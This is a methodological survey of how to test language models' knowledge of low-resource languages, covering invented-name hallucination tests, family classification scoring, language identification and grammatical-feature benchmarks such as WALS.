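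This produced 109,573 candidates. The 28.3% that occurred at least once in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, were discarded. Thinning out the overused patterns left 36,901 terms and 25,510 named entities. Two English speakers found the invented terms about as plausible as rare real ones, but rated the invented entities as less specific. In a further check of 2,260 concepts, a model with web search flagged 4.6% as existing, and Dolma contained variants of 6.9% of them. Removing these concepts hardly changed the results.

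The authors asked about each concept in several ways, such as "Does the term 'X' actually exist?", "What does 'X' mean?" and "Where was 'X' discovered?" A second model then judged whether each reply abstained. Abstention here covers admitting ignorance, doubting that the concept exists, asking for context and answering about something with a similar name. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that do none of these:

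HR = (1/N) × Σ 1[reply i does not abstain]

N is the number of replies, and the term after the summation sign is 1 for a reply that treats the concept as real and 0 for any other. Since none of the concepts exist, the formula gives a false-alarm rate.

Across the six models that answered the full set, the rate was 16.2% when models were asked whether the concept exists and 33.4% when they were asked what it means. The rate also varied widely between models. Averaged over four kinds of question, it was 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, 33.9% for Mistral 7B, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 3 raises the overall average a lot, but without it the rate still roughly doubles from the first question to the second, from about 10% to 23%.

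The authors tested more models on a sample of 1,060 invented terms. These are some of the hallucination rates, in per cent:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 51 | 6 | 22 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |
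| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4 | 55 | 55 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6 | 42 | 14 | 27 |

Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, the rates mostly fell as size increased to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), then rose at 32 billion. The large Llama did worse than the small one on every question except the direct one, but it is a later version, so size may not be the only cause.

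Models that write out their reasoning before answering did well on the direct question and badly on the others. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS, whose rate for meanings fell from 55% to 41% at the medium setting. That comparison is shaky because the rates exclude unfinished answers, and at the medium setting the model finished only 80% of its answers about meanings and 25% of those about places. Specialised training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma 3 hallucinated about half as often on invented medical terms as the general version, but medical and legal versions of Mistral did worse than the original. Training a model on linguistics texts might therefore make it better or worse at spotting an invented language.

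The models that abstained most on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Like model B, they score well partly because of general caution. In a sample of 64 abstentions, 17% still contained a false statement about something related.

For low-resource languages, the most worrying result concerns rare real concepts, which occurred in Dolma at most 15 times. Models that abstained often on invented concepts also abstained often on these, with a correlation of 0.78 across models and question types, compared with 0.31 for common concepts. The authors find this useful because researchers can use invented concepts in place of rare ones to study how models handle unfamiliar topics. But it also suggests that models may have trouble telling the two apart, which would be a problem when testing whether they accept that a language exists.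 The correlation doesn't prove that they have this trouble, since a model could abstain on 90% of invented concepts and 50% of rare ones and still fit the pattern. Researchers would need hit rates for rare languages to settle the question.

### Questions that take existence for granted

*PhantomBench* suggests two reasons why models are more likely to fabricate when asked "What does 'X' mean?" about an invented term. The question presupposes that X exists, and a question about meaning leaves more room for a plausible answer. The second reason fits the paper's results better. "When was 'X' first introduced?" presupposes existence at least as firmly, but Llama 3.1 8B accepted 1% of the invented terms when asked for a date and 14% when asked directly, so presupposition can't be the whole explanation. A model can say something about "hemophilia lymphoma" by explaining its two halves, but it can't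 work out a date that way.

Questions about languages also vary in whether they presuppose that the language exists and in how long an answer they invite. "Which family does X belong to?" and "Describe the grammar of X" both presuppose that X exists, but the first needs only a short answer, while the second leaves room for pages of invention. Most real questions presuppose existence, since someone who wants the word for "water" in a language does not first ask whether the language exists. A test that asks only whether a language exists is therefore likely to underestimate how often a model treats an invented language as real.

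A prompt that presupposes a language exists can also make a model accept a real language. This may have happened when Ramji and Ramji's prompt asked for a language family and the model classified the "imaginary" language as an isolate. To see whether a wording does more to help models accept real languages or to make them accept invented ones, a tester has to try it with both kinds of name. If hits (real languages accepted) and false alarms (invented ones accepted) rise together, the wording has mainly lowered the model's criterion for accepting any name. If only false alarms rise, the model has become worse at telling real names from invented ones.

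Even small changes in wording can change a model's answer. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, asked five models which languages they supported, using 20 paraphrases of the same question. Llama 4 Maverick listed one language in reply to one paraphrase and 183 in reply to another. The question was about ability, and a model can accept that Dahalo exists without claiming to speak it, but the result is still a good reason to distrust an existence test that relies on one sentence. When the same models had to do something in a language, such as write a story or translate, they rarely refused and much more often produced something wrong.

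### Inventing a language name

*PhantomBench* has no language category, but its method can be applied to language names. Such a test would also need to check whether a model that rejects invented names rejects real ones too. The rates in *PhantomBench* can't be assumed to hold for language names until someone measures them, and they could be higher or lower. Most language names are single words with no parts to interpret, so they give a model less to build an answer on than "entermolecule chemistry" does. A model may also have learned the names of real languages from public lists, which cover nearly all known languages, even if it learned nothing else about them. But many of these names are as rare as the real concepts that models treated like invented ones in *PhantomBench*.

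Results from other fields vary too much to fill the gap. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested models on invented researchers, company founders and papers, and found that the leading models almost never treated them as known, while smaller open models made up more. The scores for invented people and papers were at most 0.02, but they are weaker evidence that models avoid fabrication than they seem. The scoring gives credit only for facts that a judge can verify, so a model that made up a whole career would also score close to zero.

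Good invented names are hard to make. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for inventing names of cities, countries, drugs and diseases. A program counts how often each letter follows another in real names and builds new names with similar letter patterns. The authors then removed any that matched existing names in databases or turned up in web searches. For languages, it would be best to build the names separately for each region, because a name with the letter patterns of New Guinea would look odd in Siberia and a model could reject it for that reason alone.

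*MemoReason* (2026) forbids inventing names by slightly altering well-known ones or by adding an ending such as "-ish" or "-ian" to a real root. "Xangime" would fail because it is one letter away from Bangime, and a model that accepted it might have assumed a typing error. A tester who follows the rule about endings should also check how many of the real names have them. If "-ish" occurs only among the real names, a model can use it to tell real languages from invented ones.

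How plausible the invented names look affects the result. In *PhantomBench*, models hallucinated slightly more often about concepts that looked more plausible, with correlations of around 0.2. A model with a 10% false-alarm rate on clumsy names may therefore be no better at recognising invented names than one with a 20% rate on convincing names. Two models can be compared fairly only if they are tested on the same names.

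### Names that are hard to score

Many languages have several names. A model might deny that Numma-guhooni exists but accept Dahalo, which is another name for the same language. Testing each language under at least two names would distinguish failure to recognize a name from failure to recognize the language. When a test uses an older name, a reply that speakers now prefer a different one should count as accepting the language.

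Shared names cause the opposite problem. A model that can identify only one of the two languages that have been called Male can answer yes when the tester means the other. The tester can ask for the location afterwards and count a yes as a hit only if the location is right. If the question gives a location for real languages, it must also give one for invented languages, or the model will be able to tell which names are real by whether a location is given.

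The wording of a question about an extinct language can make a correct answer look like a denial. Asked "Does Gamela exist?", a model may correctly answer no because nobody speaks it any more. "Is or was there a language called Gamela?" avoids this problem. Emok and other languages that never existed should not be included among the test's real languages. They would also make poor invented names, because a model may have learned from reference works that they were real.

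A tester who starts from Glottolog's count of spoken first languages will leave out signed languages. The names of sign languages are also unusually easy to guess, because many come from a country or people. A model could accept Kurdish Sign Language even if the name never appeared in its training data. The invented names need to have the same form, and each needs a thorough check that it isn't real, since a plausible name may well belong to a sign language that few linguists have described. The tester should also record replies that accept the name but describe the language as a set of gestures or a code for a spoken language, because these are still denials that it is a language in its own right.

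Constructed languages need their own category. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collects data on 21 that have both an ISO code and a Glottolog entry as an "Artificial Language", including Esperanto, Klingon and Sindarin. A model is right to say that Sindarin exists, but GPT-3 was wrong to give it as the source of a word from a natural language. Counting these languages as real may also inflate a model's score. Jeong and colleagues found 40,167 Klingon-English sentence pairs, and most languages in Joshi and colleagues' lowest class have far less text than that, so a model could easily be surer that Klingon exists than that Dahalo does.

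The hardest names to score are those that appear in no source. *PhantomBench* treats absence from Dolma as a sign that a concept does not exist. This is reasonable for medical terms, because doctors publish a lot and mostly in a few large languages. Absence is weak evidence that a language does not exist, because its speakers may write little, linguists may have mentioned it only in a printed survey, or the tester may have searched for only one of several spellings of its name. Dolma's text also ends in 2023, before ISO added Yamben. Checks against Glottolog and ISO catch many of these cases if they cover dialects and alternative names. Lists of villages, rivers and clans would catch others, because people often name their speech after them.

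*PhantomBench* reports that searching the web often helps chatbots abstain on invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. A search for a real language with almost no presence online may also find nothing, and the chatbot may then deny that the language exists. Testers should therefore report results with and without search separately, and should count an improvement on invented names only if the hit rate for the least documented languages has not fallen. When a model accepts an invented name and gives a specific place for it, they should show the name to someone who works on the languages of that area before marking the answer wrong.

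## Testing classification: family, dialect status, and recognising text

A model that correctly identifies a language as real can still misclassify its family, its status as a language or dialect, or text written in it. These errors need separate tests, because a model can learn from English pages that Komi-Zyrian is a Uralic language and still fail to recognise a line of Komi-Zyrian text.

### Scoring a family answer on a tree

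The simplest test is to ask a model "Which family does X belong to?" and mark each answer right or wrong. The score is hard to interpret without a majority-class baseline, which is the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. For *Fumbling in Babel*, Chen, Adebara and colleagues (2024) assembled Babel-670, a collection of texts in 670 languages. Of these languages, 386 belong to Niger-Congo, so a model could score 58% on a family test of the same languages by answering "Niger-Congo" every time.

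Right-or-wrong marking also treats all mistakes alike, though naming the wrong branch of the right family is a smaller mistake than naming the wrong family. Glottolog's family trees allow partial credit. Its path to Komi-Zyrian, a language of northern Russia, is

Uralic > Permian > Komi > Komi-Zyrian

Hierarchical precision is the share of the groups in the model's answer that lie on the true path. Hierarchical recall is the share of the groups on the true path that the model named. If P is the set of groups in the answer and T is the set of groups above the language in the database, then

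hP = |P ∩ T| / |P|

hR = |P ∩ T| / |T|

Suppose a model puts Komi-Zyrian in the Finnic branch of Uralic. The predicted set P contains Uralic and Finnic, and the true set T contains Uralic, Permian and Komi. They share only Uralic, so precision (hP) is 1/2 and recall (hR) is 1/3. Both sets exclude the language itself because the question names it, so it would match in every answer. The last column below combines the two scores as 2 × hP × hR / (hP + hR).

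| Groups in the answer | hP | hR | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uralic, Permian, Komi | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uralic, Finno-Ugric, Permian | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Uralic | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Uralic, Finnic | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Turkic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that stops at "Uralic" scores higher than one that goes on to name the wrong branch, as a tester who wants to discourage fabrication would hope. The scoring is less fair to a model that places Permian inside Finno-Ugric. Many handbooks do the same, but Glottolog's tree has no such group, so the model loses marks for following a handbook. The tester can ignore groups that Glottolog lacks, provided that some published classification supports them. Without that condition, a model could invent a branch without losing marks.

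Language isolates have no groups above them, so T is empty and recall is undefined. Giving each isolate the single label "isolate" solves this. An answer of "I don't know" leaves P empty and should be counted separately as an abstention.

### Families inferred from puzzle data

Some evidence about families comes from the translation puzzles that Ramji and Ramji gave to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Before solving a puzzle, each model had to write practice puzzles in other languages of the same family, and in most cases it named the family as it did so. Ramji and Ramji report the results for each of 19 languages. Added up over all 272 questions, they look like this:

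| What the model did | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the right family, or rightly said "isolate" | 202 | 249 |
| Gave a wrong family, or wrongly said "isolate" | 5 | 11 |
| Took the language for an invented one | 33 | 10 |
| Named no family | 32 | 2 |

GPT-4o scored 74% and Llama 92%, but few of GPT-4o's failures were misclassifications. When it named a family or called the language an isolate, it was right 202 times out of 207. In its other failures, it either gave no classification or described a real language as "constructed", "fictional" or something similar. It described Bangime this way 16 times, Seri (a language of Mexico) six times and Rapa Nui (the language of Easter Island) three times.

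The prompts may have encouraged this by telling the models that they had "never seen this language before", which could make an invented language seem more likely. Ramji and Ramji noticed that both models usually placed "Mapudungan 1", the first puzzle in a language of Chile and Argentina, in the right family. With "Mapudungan 4", GPT-4o named no family and Llama suggested that the language was synthetic. The language was the same, so either the number or the particular sentences must have made the difference.

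The prompts also contained each language's name, so a model could have inferred the family from the sentences or recalled it from the name. The model's own explanation doesn't settle which. GPT-4o's explanation cited Polynesian patterns in the Rapa Nui examples, but the name alone would have been enough to identify the family. Testing with the name only, then the sentences only, then both would help show what a model remembers.

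The answer key is also lenient and partly disputed. Ramji and Ramji wrote the family labels themselves and accepted larger or smaller groups than the one listed. They put Dogon in Niger-Congo, but Glottolog treats it as a separate family. Each model got six answers right for Dogon by their key, and all six would be wrong by Glottolog. They also praise Llama's grasp of family trees, quoting its statement that Chimalapa Zoque, a language of Mexico, belongs to the Zoquean branch of "Zoque-Tzeltalan", within Mayan. Their own key lists the language under Mixe-Zoque, which is a different family from Mayan. If the true path is Mixe-Zoque and then Zoquean, Llama's path matches only on Zoquean, giving it a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1/2, yet they counted all 12 of its answers for this language as right.

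### Language or dialect

Answers about whether a variety is a language or a dialect are harder to score, because people judge this by several criteria that can conflict.

Mutual intelligibility means that speakers of two varieties can understand each other without studying. It comes in degrees, and one side often understands more than the other. Along a chain of villages, neighbours may understand each other easily while people from the two ends do not, so there is no obvious place to draw a border. Hardly anyone would call Slovak a dialect of Czech, yet the two are so close that many sentences are correct in both, such as "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"). Tichý and Libovický (2026) collected 655 of these sentences for *CHALIS*, a set of difficult texts for language identification.

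Varieties that differ much more can still count as one language if their speakers share norms. Speakers of Moroccan and Iraqi Arabic may struggle to understand each other, but they learn the same written standard. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) saw the effects of this when volunteers labelled lines of web text for *CommonLID*. Annotators rarely disagreed, but in 1,218 of the 2,043 cases where they gave a line two different labels, both labels were kinds of Arabic.

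Political recognition can make varieties count as separate languages when the other two criteria would count them as one. Tichý and Libovický quote the old joke that a language is "a dialect with an army and navy". ISO has separate codes for Serbian, Croatian, Bosnian and Montenegrin. It also has a code for the four together as a macrolanguage, its term for a group that people treat as one language for some purposes. Glottolog lists a single language, Serbian-Croatian-Bosnian, so whether Croatian counts as a separate language depends on which of the two is used as the answer key.

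Recognition also changes while speech stays much the same. In *Tell Me a Singlish Joke* (Anthropology News, 2024), the anthropologist Joshua Babcock recounts how Singapore's government began a campaign against Singlish, the country's colloquial English, in 2000. Many Singaporeans now celebrate it as the most Singaporean thing there is. Babcock also describes a user who got a Singlish joke from ChatGPT and then told it, "Now say it in Manglish", Malaysia's colloquial English. ChatGPT agreed, replying that it could produce text in multiple languages. Under a similar post, one commenter objected that Singlish and Manglish are almost the same near the border.

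ChatGPT's reply is weak evidence that it classifies Singlish and Manglish as separate, because the request assumed that they were. A tester could ask a model how the two differ and, in a new conversation, ask it why they count as the same variety. If the model accepts both assumptions, it does not classify them consistently.

It also helps to ask about one criterion at a time. ISO's code list shows whether a variety has a separate code, and researchers have tested how well speakers of some pairs of varieties understand each other. If the question is simply "Is Shaetlan a language or a dialect?", a reply that accurately describes the dispute deserves full marks. For example, it could mention both the common view of Shaetlan as a dialect of Scots and its separate ISO code. "It is a dialect of Scots" presents one position as settled, and the scorer should count such replies separately from factual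 errors. A reply that cites a nonexistent court ruling is a fabrication, whichever side it supports.

A model could score well under this rule by calling every case disputed. The test therefore also needs settled cases, such as whether Basque is a dialect of Spanish. It is not, so a model that reports a debate among linguists on this question has fabricated it. The share of settled cases that a model calls disputed corresponds to the false-alarm rate in a test with invented names.

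### Naming the language of a text

Chen and colleagues used Babel-670 to test the mid-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The scores are now history, but they show how strongly the form of the question affects the result. The test had 15 sentences in each language, and each prompt contained ten sentences, usually in ten different languages. At the easy level, the prompt listed the names of those languages. At the medium level, it listed 30 names, about 20 of them decoys. At the hard level, it gave no list. These are the accuracies without worked examples:

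| Level | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 24.9% | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| Medium | 19.8% | 48.7% | 49.1% |
| Hard | 12.7% | 20.0% | 28.3% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the fall partly to lucky guesses, which are more likely with a short list, and partly to languages that the model recognised only weakly. Lucky guesses can explain little of it. Suppose GPT-4 recognised two sentences in ten and matched the other eight to the remaining names at random. It would get one more right on average and score 30%, less than half its actual score. It must have weakly recognised many languages, well enough to pick the name from a list of ten but not to produce it unaided. The hard level most closely resembles what happens when someone pastes an unfamiliar sentence into a chatbot.

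The prompts allowed the answer "Unknown" at every level, but it counted as a miss. Accuracy therefore does not distinguish a model that abstained on all the sentences it did not recognise from one that wrongly called them all Yoruba.

Scores also varied widely between languages, which the average does not show. Chen and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each language, which combines the share of its sentences that the model labelled correctly with the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct. At the hard level, even with lenient marking, GPT-4 had an F1 of zero for 382 languages and above 90% for 100 languages. Differences in writing system explain part of this variation. Georgian and Thai, each the only language in the test with its script, scored 100%, while 581 languages in the Latin alphabet averaged 17.6%. A model may therefore identify Georgian correctly by recognising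 only its letters.

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues compared more recent models with GlotLID, a program built only to identify languages. They combined *CommonLID* with five other test sets and averaged F1 over languages, so that small languages counted as much as large ones.

| | 1,351 languages | African languages | 76 widely supported languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 90.0 | 90.6 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.3 | 66.6 | 91.8 |
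| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 57.3 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 60.4 | 55.1 | 76.4 |

GPT-5, a 2025 model, scores close to GlotLID on the 76 widely supported languages but about 20 points lower on the full set. These scores aren't comparable with GPT-4's 28.3%, because the languages, texts and measure all differ. But GPT-5 outscored GPT-4o in the same test, which does show progress.

The gap between GPT-5 and GlotLID is probably smaller than it looks, because GlotLID learned many of the smallest languages from Bible translations, which also supply most of the test sentences for those languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues consider it currently impossible to measure performance meaningfully for the languages with the fewest resources, since little text remains that a classifier has not already trained on.

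Clean, translated text can also be inadequate for testing how well a program separates similar languages. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) found that two common test sets, one of them made from translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, were not sufficient for this purpose. It added new tests for the varieties in the Serbian-Croatian group and for Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written standards of Norwegian.

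### When a related answer counts as right

The lenient marking in Babel-670 raised GPT-4's score at the hard level by 8.3 points, or about 830 sentences. Answers counted as correct under lenient marking but not strict marking if they gave another name for the same language ("Español" for Spanish), the name of a larger group ("Dinka" for Southwestern Dinka), or the name of a sister variety ("Northeastern Dinka" for Southwestern Dinka).

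Other names for the same language clearly deserve credit, since 636 of the 670 languages have more than one name. Group names are often fair answers too. GPT-4 answered "Yiddish" for every sentence in Eastern Yiddish, and few people would call that a mistake. It also answered "Chinese" for every sentence in Cantonese, which is much less informative because it doesn't show that the model can tell Cantonese from Mandarin. Chen and colleagues list 25 languages for which more than half of GPT-4's answers were a group name. Those answers account for about 340 of the 830 extra sentences.

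Naming a sister variety, by contrast, is a specific, false claim, as when a Southwestern Dinka sentence is labelled "Northeastern Dinka". The rule also treats any two languages whose lists of names overlap as sisters, on the assumption that they must be related to some degree. Babel-670 includes two languages called Kisi, one from Tanzania and one from Guinea, and the rule would accept either in place of the other, although nobody regards them as dialects of one language.

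Lenient marking therefore corrects some unfairness but hides some misclassification, and a single score can't show how much of each. A tester should report separate counts of answers that name the right language (under any of its names), a larger group that contains it, a sister variety, and an unrelated language. *CommonLID* can be too strict because its automatic code matching can miss the link between a macrolanguage and its members, so a model that answers "Arabic" for Egyptian Arabic may get no credit.

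### Where the errors go

When a model misidentifies the language of a text, it may choose a larger related language or a better-known one that looks somewhat similar. GPT-4 made both kinds of error in Babel-670. It answered "Yoruba" for many African languages that use accents and other marks on their letters. These included Igala, a close relative of Yoruba in Nigeria, and Keliko, a language from the area around South Sudan that belongs to a different family. Keliko's spelling looks a little like Yoruba's, and Yoruba is the best-known African language written with such marks.

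GPT-4 also labelled many sentences in other languages as English or French. It labelled every English and French sentence correctly, but these false positives lowered its F1 to 77% for English and 56% for French. The scores imply that about three in eight of the sentences it called English, and three in five of those it called French, were in another language. Some of these sentences were in Nigerian Pidgin, which takes most of its words from English. Others were in Somali or Swahili, which are unrelated to English, and Chen and colleagues suggest that English words mixed into the text misled the model.

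When programs built only for language identification make mistakes, they more often choose a related language. Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues (2025) examined 3,448 errors made by their classifier, *ConLID*. In 99.6% of them, the wrong language used the same script as the right one, and in most it also had more data. The classifier confused Chimborazo Highland Quichua with 15 other languages, but in 60% of those errors it chose Southern Pastaza Quechua, which belongs to the same family and is also spoken in Ecuador.

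*CHALIS* tests whether classifiers favour the larger of two related languages by using sentences that are correct in both. The text gives a classifier no evidence for choosing one language over the other, so a forced choice reveals its bias. GlotLID labelled 97% of the sentences shared by Portuguese and Galician as Portuguese and 2% as Galician. The bias does not always favour the larger language. Another classifier, FastText, labelled 62% of the shared Czech and Slovak sentences as Slovak, which has about half as many speakers as Czech. A chatbot could correctly answer that a sentence is correct in both languages, and a test should accept that answer.

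Similar names may also cause errors that look like the result of kinship or contact between languages. *AfroScope* (2026) attributes most confusions between African languages to macrolanguages or geographic proximity, and gives the codes for Bassa and Basaa as an example of proximity. But Bassa is spoken in Liberia and Basaa in Cameroon, more than 2,000 kilometres away, so text filed under the wrong code is a more likely explanation.

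A related pattern appears in the language of models' replies. In *Are the LLMs Capable of Maintaining at Least the Language Genus?*, Mitrović, Kletz and colleagues (2025) checked whether models answered questions in the language of the question or a close relative, such as another Germanic language. The smallest Llama 2 model did so 17% of the time and otherwise tended to switch to English. Apertus-8B, which was trained on about 1,800 languages, did so 92% of the time. That figure includes replies in the language of the question, so it does not show that Apertus falls back on related languages. The Llama result suggests that when a model handles a language poorly, it may switch to the language it handles best rather than to a related one.

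To separate the two kinds of drift, a tester should record for each error whether the wrong language is related to the right one and whether it has more text online. Some errors fit neither pattern, such as GPT-3's tendency to label Australian words as Dinka. The tester also needs to estimate how often wrong answers would be related languages by chance. Most of the languages in Babel-670 belong to Niger-Congo, as does Yoruba, so a model that answered "Yoruba" for every sentence it did not recognise would seem to favour related languages. Shuffling the wrong answers among the misidentified sentences gives the chance rate, and only a rate clearly above it is evidence that relatedness influenced the model's answers.

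## Testing knowledge of grammatical features, with and without the grammar book

A model can guess a good deal about a language's grammar from its family, because related languages tend to share features. To test a model's knowledge of individual languages, researchers ask it for the feature values that linguists have recorded in WALS or Grambank. Some tests are closed-book, and others are open-book, with a grammar or extracts from one provided. Asking the same questions both ways helps to explain wrong answers, since a model may not know the fact, misread the grammar, or fail to recognise its terms.

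### From WALS feature to test question

Arčon and colleagues turned each of the 192 WALS features into a question with a gap for the name of a language. One question is "How are the concepts of 'hand' and 'arm' expressed in the X language?" The options are "Identity", for languages with a single word for both, and "Differentiation", for languages with separate words. The researchers asked each model about each feature once for every language with a recorded value for that feature.

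Each prompt contained the question, the options and an instruction to pick one without explaining, but no worked examples. An answer counted as right if it matched the value in WALS. For each feature, accuracy is the share of languages for which the model chose the right value. The overall score is the unweighted average of the 192 accuracies, so features recorded for very few languages count as much as the best-covered ones.

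| | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common value | 0.539 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 0.367 | 0.228 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.265 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.246 | 0.129 |
| Choosing an option at random | 0.234 | not reported |

All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the best current models are far stronger, so the scores are more useful for understanding the test than for judging today's chatbots.

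Only GPT-4o scores well above chance, although Arčon and colleagues describe all three models this way. Gemma beats random choice by 1.2 percentage points. It still does not seem to be choosing at random, because it is more accurate on languages with more digital resources. In the sample of 100 well-covered languages, the correlation between resources and accuracy is 0.60 for Gemma and 0.71 for Llama.

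### What it means to lose to a constant answer

No model came close to the majority-class baseline in the top row of the table. A model with real knowledge could still score below this baseline, which always gives the most common value. For example, if a feature has values A, B and C in 80, 15 and 5 of 100 languages, answering A every time gives an accuracy of 0.80.

It is harder to get a high macro F1 this way. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each value, so rare values count as much as common ones. If the model always answers A, its precision for A is 0.80, because 80 of its 100 answers are right, and its recall is 1, because it labels every A language correctly. F1 for A is then 2 × 0.80 × 1 / (0.80 + 1), or 0.89. F1 for B and C is zero, so macro F1 is 0.89 / 3, or about 0.30.

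Now suppose a second model labels 60 of the A languages correctly, 15 as B, and 5 as C. It also correctly labels 12 of the B languages and 4 of the C languages, and answers A for the remaining B and C languages.

| | Always answers A | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Right among the 80 A languages | 80 | 60 |
| Right among the 15 B languages | 0 | 12 |
| Right among the 5 C languages | 0 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.76 |
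| Macro F1 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

The second model is less accurate overall, but it can pick out most of the unusual languages, which a constant answer never can. The constant answer also has an unfair advantage, because a tester has to look at the answer key to find the most common value.

Arčon and colleagues do not give a macro F1 for the constant-answer baseline. It would be about 0.16 for a feature with the average chance rate and the average share for its most common value. By this rough estimate, GPT-4o probably beats the baseline with its macro F1 of 0.228, while Llama and Gemma probably do not.

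Without an "unknown" option in the prompt, each score mixes knowledge with guesswork. If GPT-4o knew a share k of the answers and chose at random for the rest, then

k + (1 − k) × 0.234 = 0.367

which makes k about 0.17. The same sum gives 0.04 for Llama and 0.02 for Gemma. Real guesses are unlikely to be random, so these are only illustrations. But if a model knew 17% of the answers and gave the most common value for everything else, it would score about 0.62. Losing to the baseline therefore shows that GPT-4o guesses badly when it does not know, and is compatible with its knowing a fair number of facts.

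It also casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that the models' knowledge reflects the dominant patterns across the world's languages. A model that followed those patterns would score close to 0.539.

The English results help check the questions themselves. GPT-4o answered 69.8% of the questions about English correctly, and its best score, for Hebrew, was only slightly higher at 70.2%. Its training data included an enormous amount about English grammar, so lack of information is unlikely to explain why it missed three questions in ten. Some of the errors probably come from the format, such as questions that sort the number of consonants into bands without stating the boundaries. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-4o's score on a low-resource language with 70% than with 100%. Its lowest score, 25.4% for Maricopa, an Indigenous language of Arizona, is still about 45 points below that baseline.

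### Easier and harder areas of grammar

WALS sorts its features into areas such as word order and phonology, the study of sound systems. All three models were most accurate on vocabulary and on categories of the verb, such as tense. They were least accurate on phonology, the structure of noun phrases, and sign languages. Some of these areas are easier than others for a constant answer too, so Arčon and colleagues also calculated the relative gain over the baseline:

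relative gain = (accuracy − baseline) / baseline

A model that scores 0.60 on a feature with a baseline of 0.80 has a gain of −0.25. GPT-4o's average gain was negative in every area. It ranged from −0.03 for categories of the noun, such as number and gender, to −0.59 for sign languages, with −0.14 for morphology (the structure of words) and −0.47 for noun phrases.

These averages can be hard to interpret because a lower baseline allows a larger relative gain. With a baseline of 0.80, a perfect score is a gain of 0.25, but with a baseline of 0.25, an accuracy of 0.50 is a gain of 1. In an equally weighted average, that one result would cancel out gains of −0.20 on five other features. GPT-4o's near tie on noun categories could therefore come from a few features with low baselines. The number of features on which it beat the baseline would be easier to interpret.

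The paper suggests that models do better on topics that people write about more online. For nine of the areas, it compared accuracy with the number of Google results for the names of the features. The correlation was 0.72 for GPT-4o, 0.57 for Gemma and 0.05 for Llama. With only nine points, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so only GPT-4o's is. The number of Google results also measures how much people write about a topic such as tone in general, not about tone in a particular language.

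### What predicts a language's score

Differences between languages are easier to explain. In the 100-language sample, GPT-4o scored between 65% and 70% on its ten best languages, which included Russian, Thai and Finnish. It scored between 25% and 31% on its ten worst, which included Imonda, Barasano and Wichí. Llama's scores ranged from 51% for French to 17% for Kayardild, and Gemma's from 43% for Spanish to 14% for Kutenai.

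To see what lay behind these differences, Arčon and colleagues divided the languages into high, middle and low scorers and trained a random forest to predict the group. A random forest combines the votes of many simple decision trees, and it gives each property a number for how much it helped. They used eight properties, including these four:

| Property of the language | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-3-27B |
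|---|---|---|---|
| Number of Wikipedia articles | 0.148 | 0.151 | 0.136 |
| Resource class | 0.125 | 0.124 | 0.103 |
| Structural distance from English | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| Language family | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.015 |

The forest's predictions scored 0.58 for GPT-4o, 0.59 for Llama and 0.40 for Gemma, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the eight properties together explain a good part of the differences, but not all of them.

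Wikipedia size ranks first for all three models, probably because languages with a large Wikipedia also have more written about them in English. A count of English pages about each language would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

Structural distance from English comes third, which Arčon and colleagues attribute to the large amount of English in the training data. But a model that defaulted to the English value would also do better on languages that resemble English, even if it had learned nothing about them. If models do this, their wrong answers should match the English value more often than chance. The researchers could check this with the answers they already have.

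Language family ranks last, but this may only reflect the choice of languages. The WALS editors picked the 100 languages to be as varied as possible, so most families have very few members in the sample, and a forest can learn little about a family from one or two languages. The result also doesn't show whether models use a language's relatives to guess its features.

### Knowledge or a guess from relatives

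A model may answer a question about a small language correctly by inferring the answer from the language's family. If it has read that a language is Turkic, it can answer that the verb comes last and will usually be right, even if it has read nothing about that language's grammar. Comparing the model with the worldwide baseline does not reveal such inferences, because the most common value in a family is often not the most common one in the world.

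A stricter baseline is the most common value in the language's own family. For each question, the tester leaves out the language being tested and counts the values recorded for its relatives. For isolates, and for languages whose relatives have no recorded value, the tester can use the most common value worldwide.

Suppose a family has 40 languages with a recorded word order, and the verb comes last in 34 and in the middle in the other six. The family baseline scores 34 out of 40, or 85%. A model that answers "last" every time also scores 85%, as does a model that gets 30 of the 34 and four of the six right. The second model answers "middle" for eight languages, and half of those have that order, compared with 15% of the family, so its answers reflect some information about individual languages. A tester who compared only the totals would miss this, so the languages that differ from their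 family need a separate score.

There should be enough of these cases to make the comparison worthwhile. Ploeger and colleagues report that 32% of languages have their closest match in Grambank outside their own family. That figure is based on similarity across all features together, so a language whose closest match is a relative can still differ from its family on any one feature.

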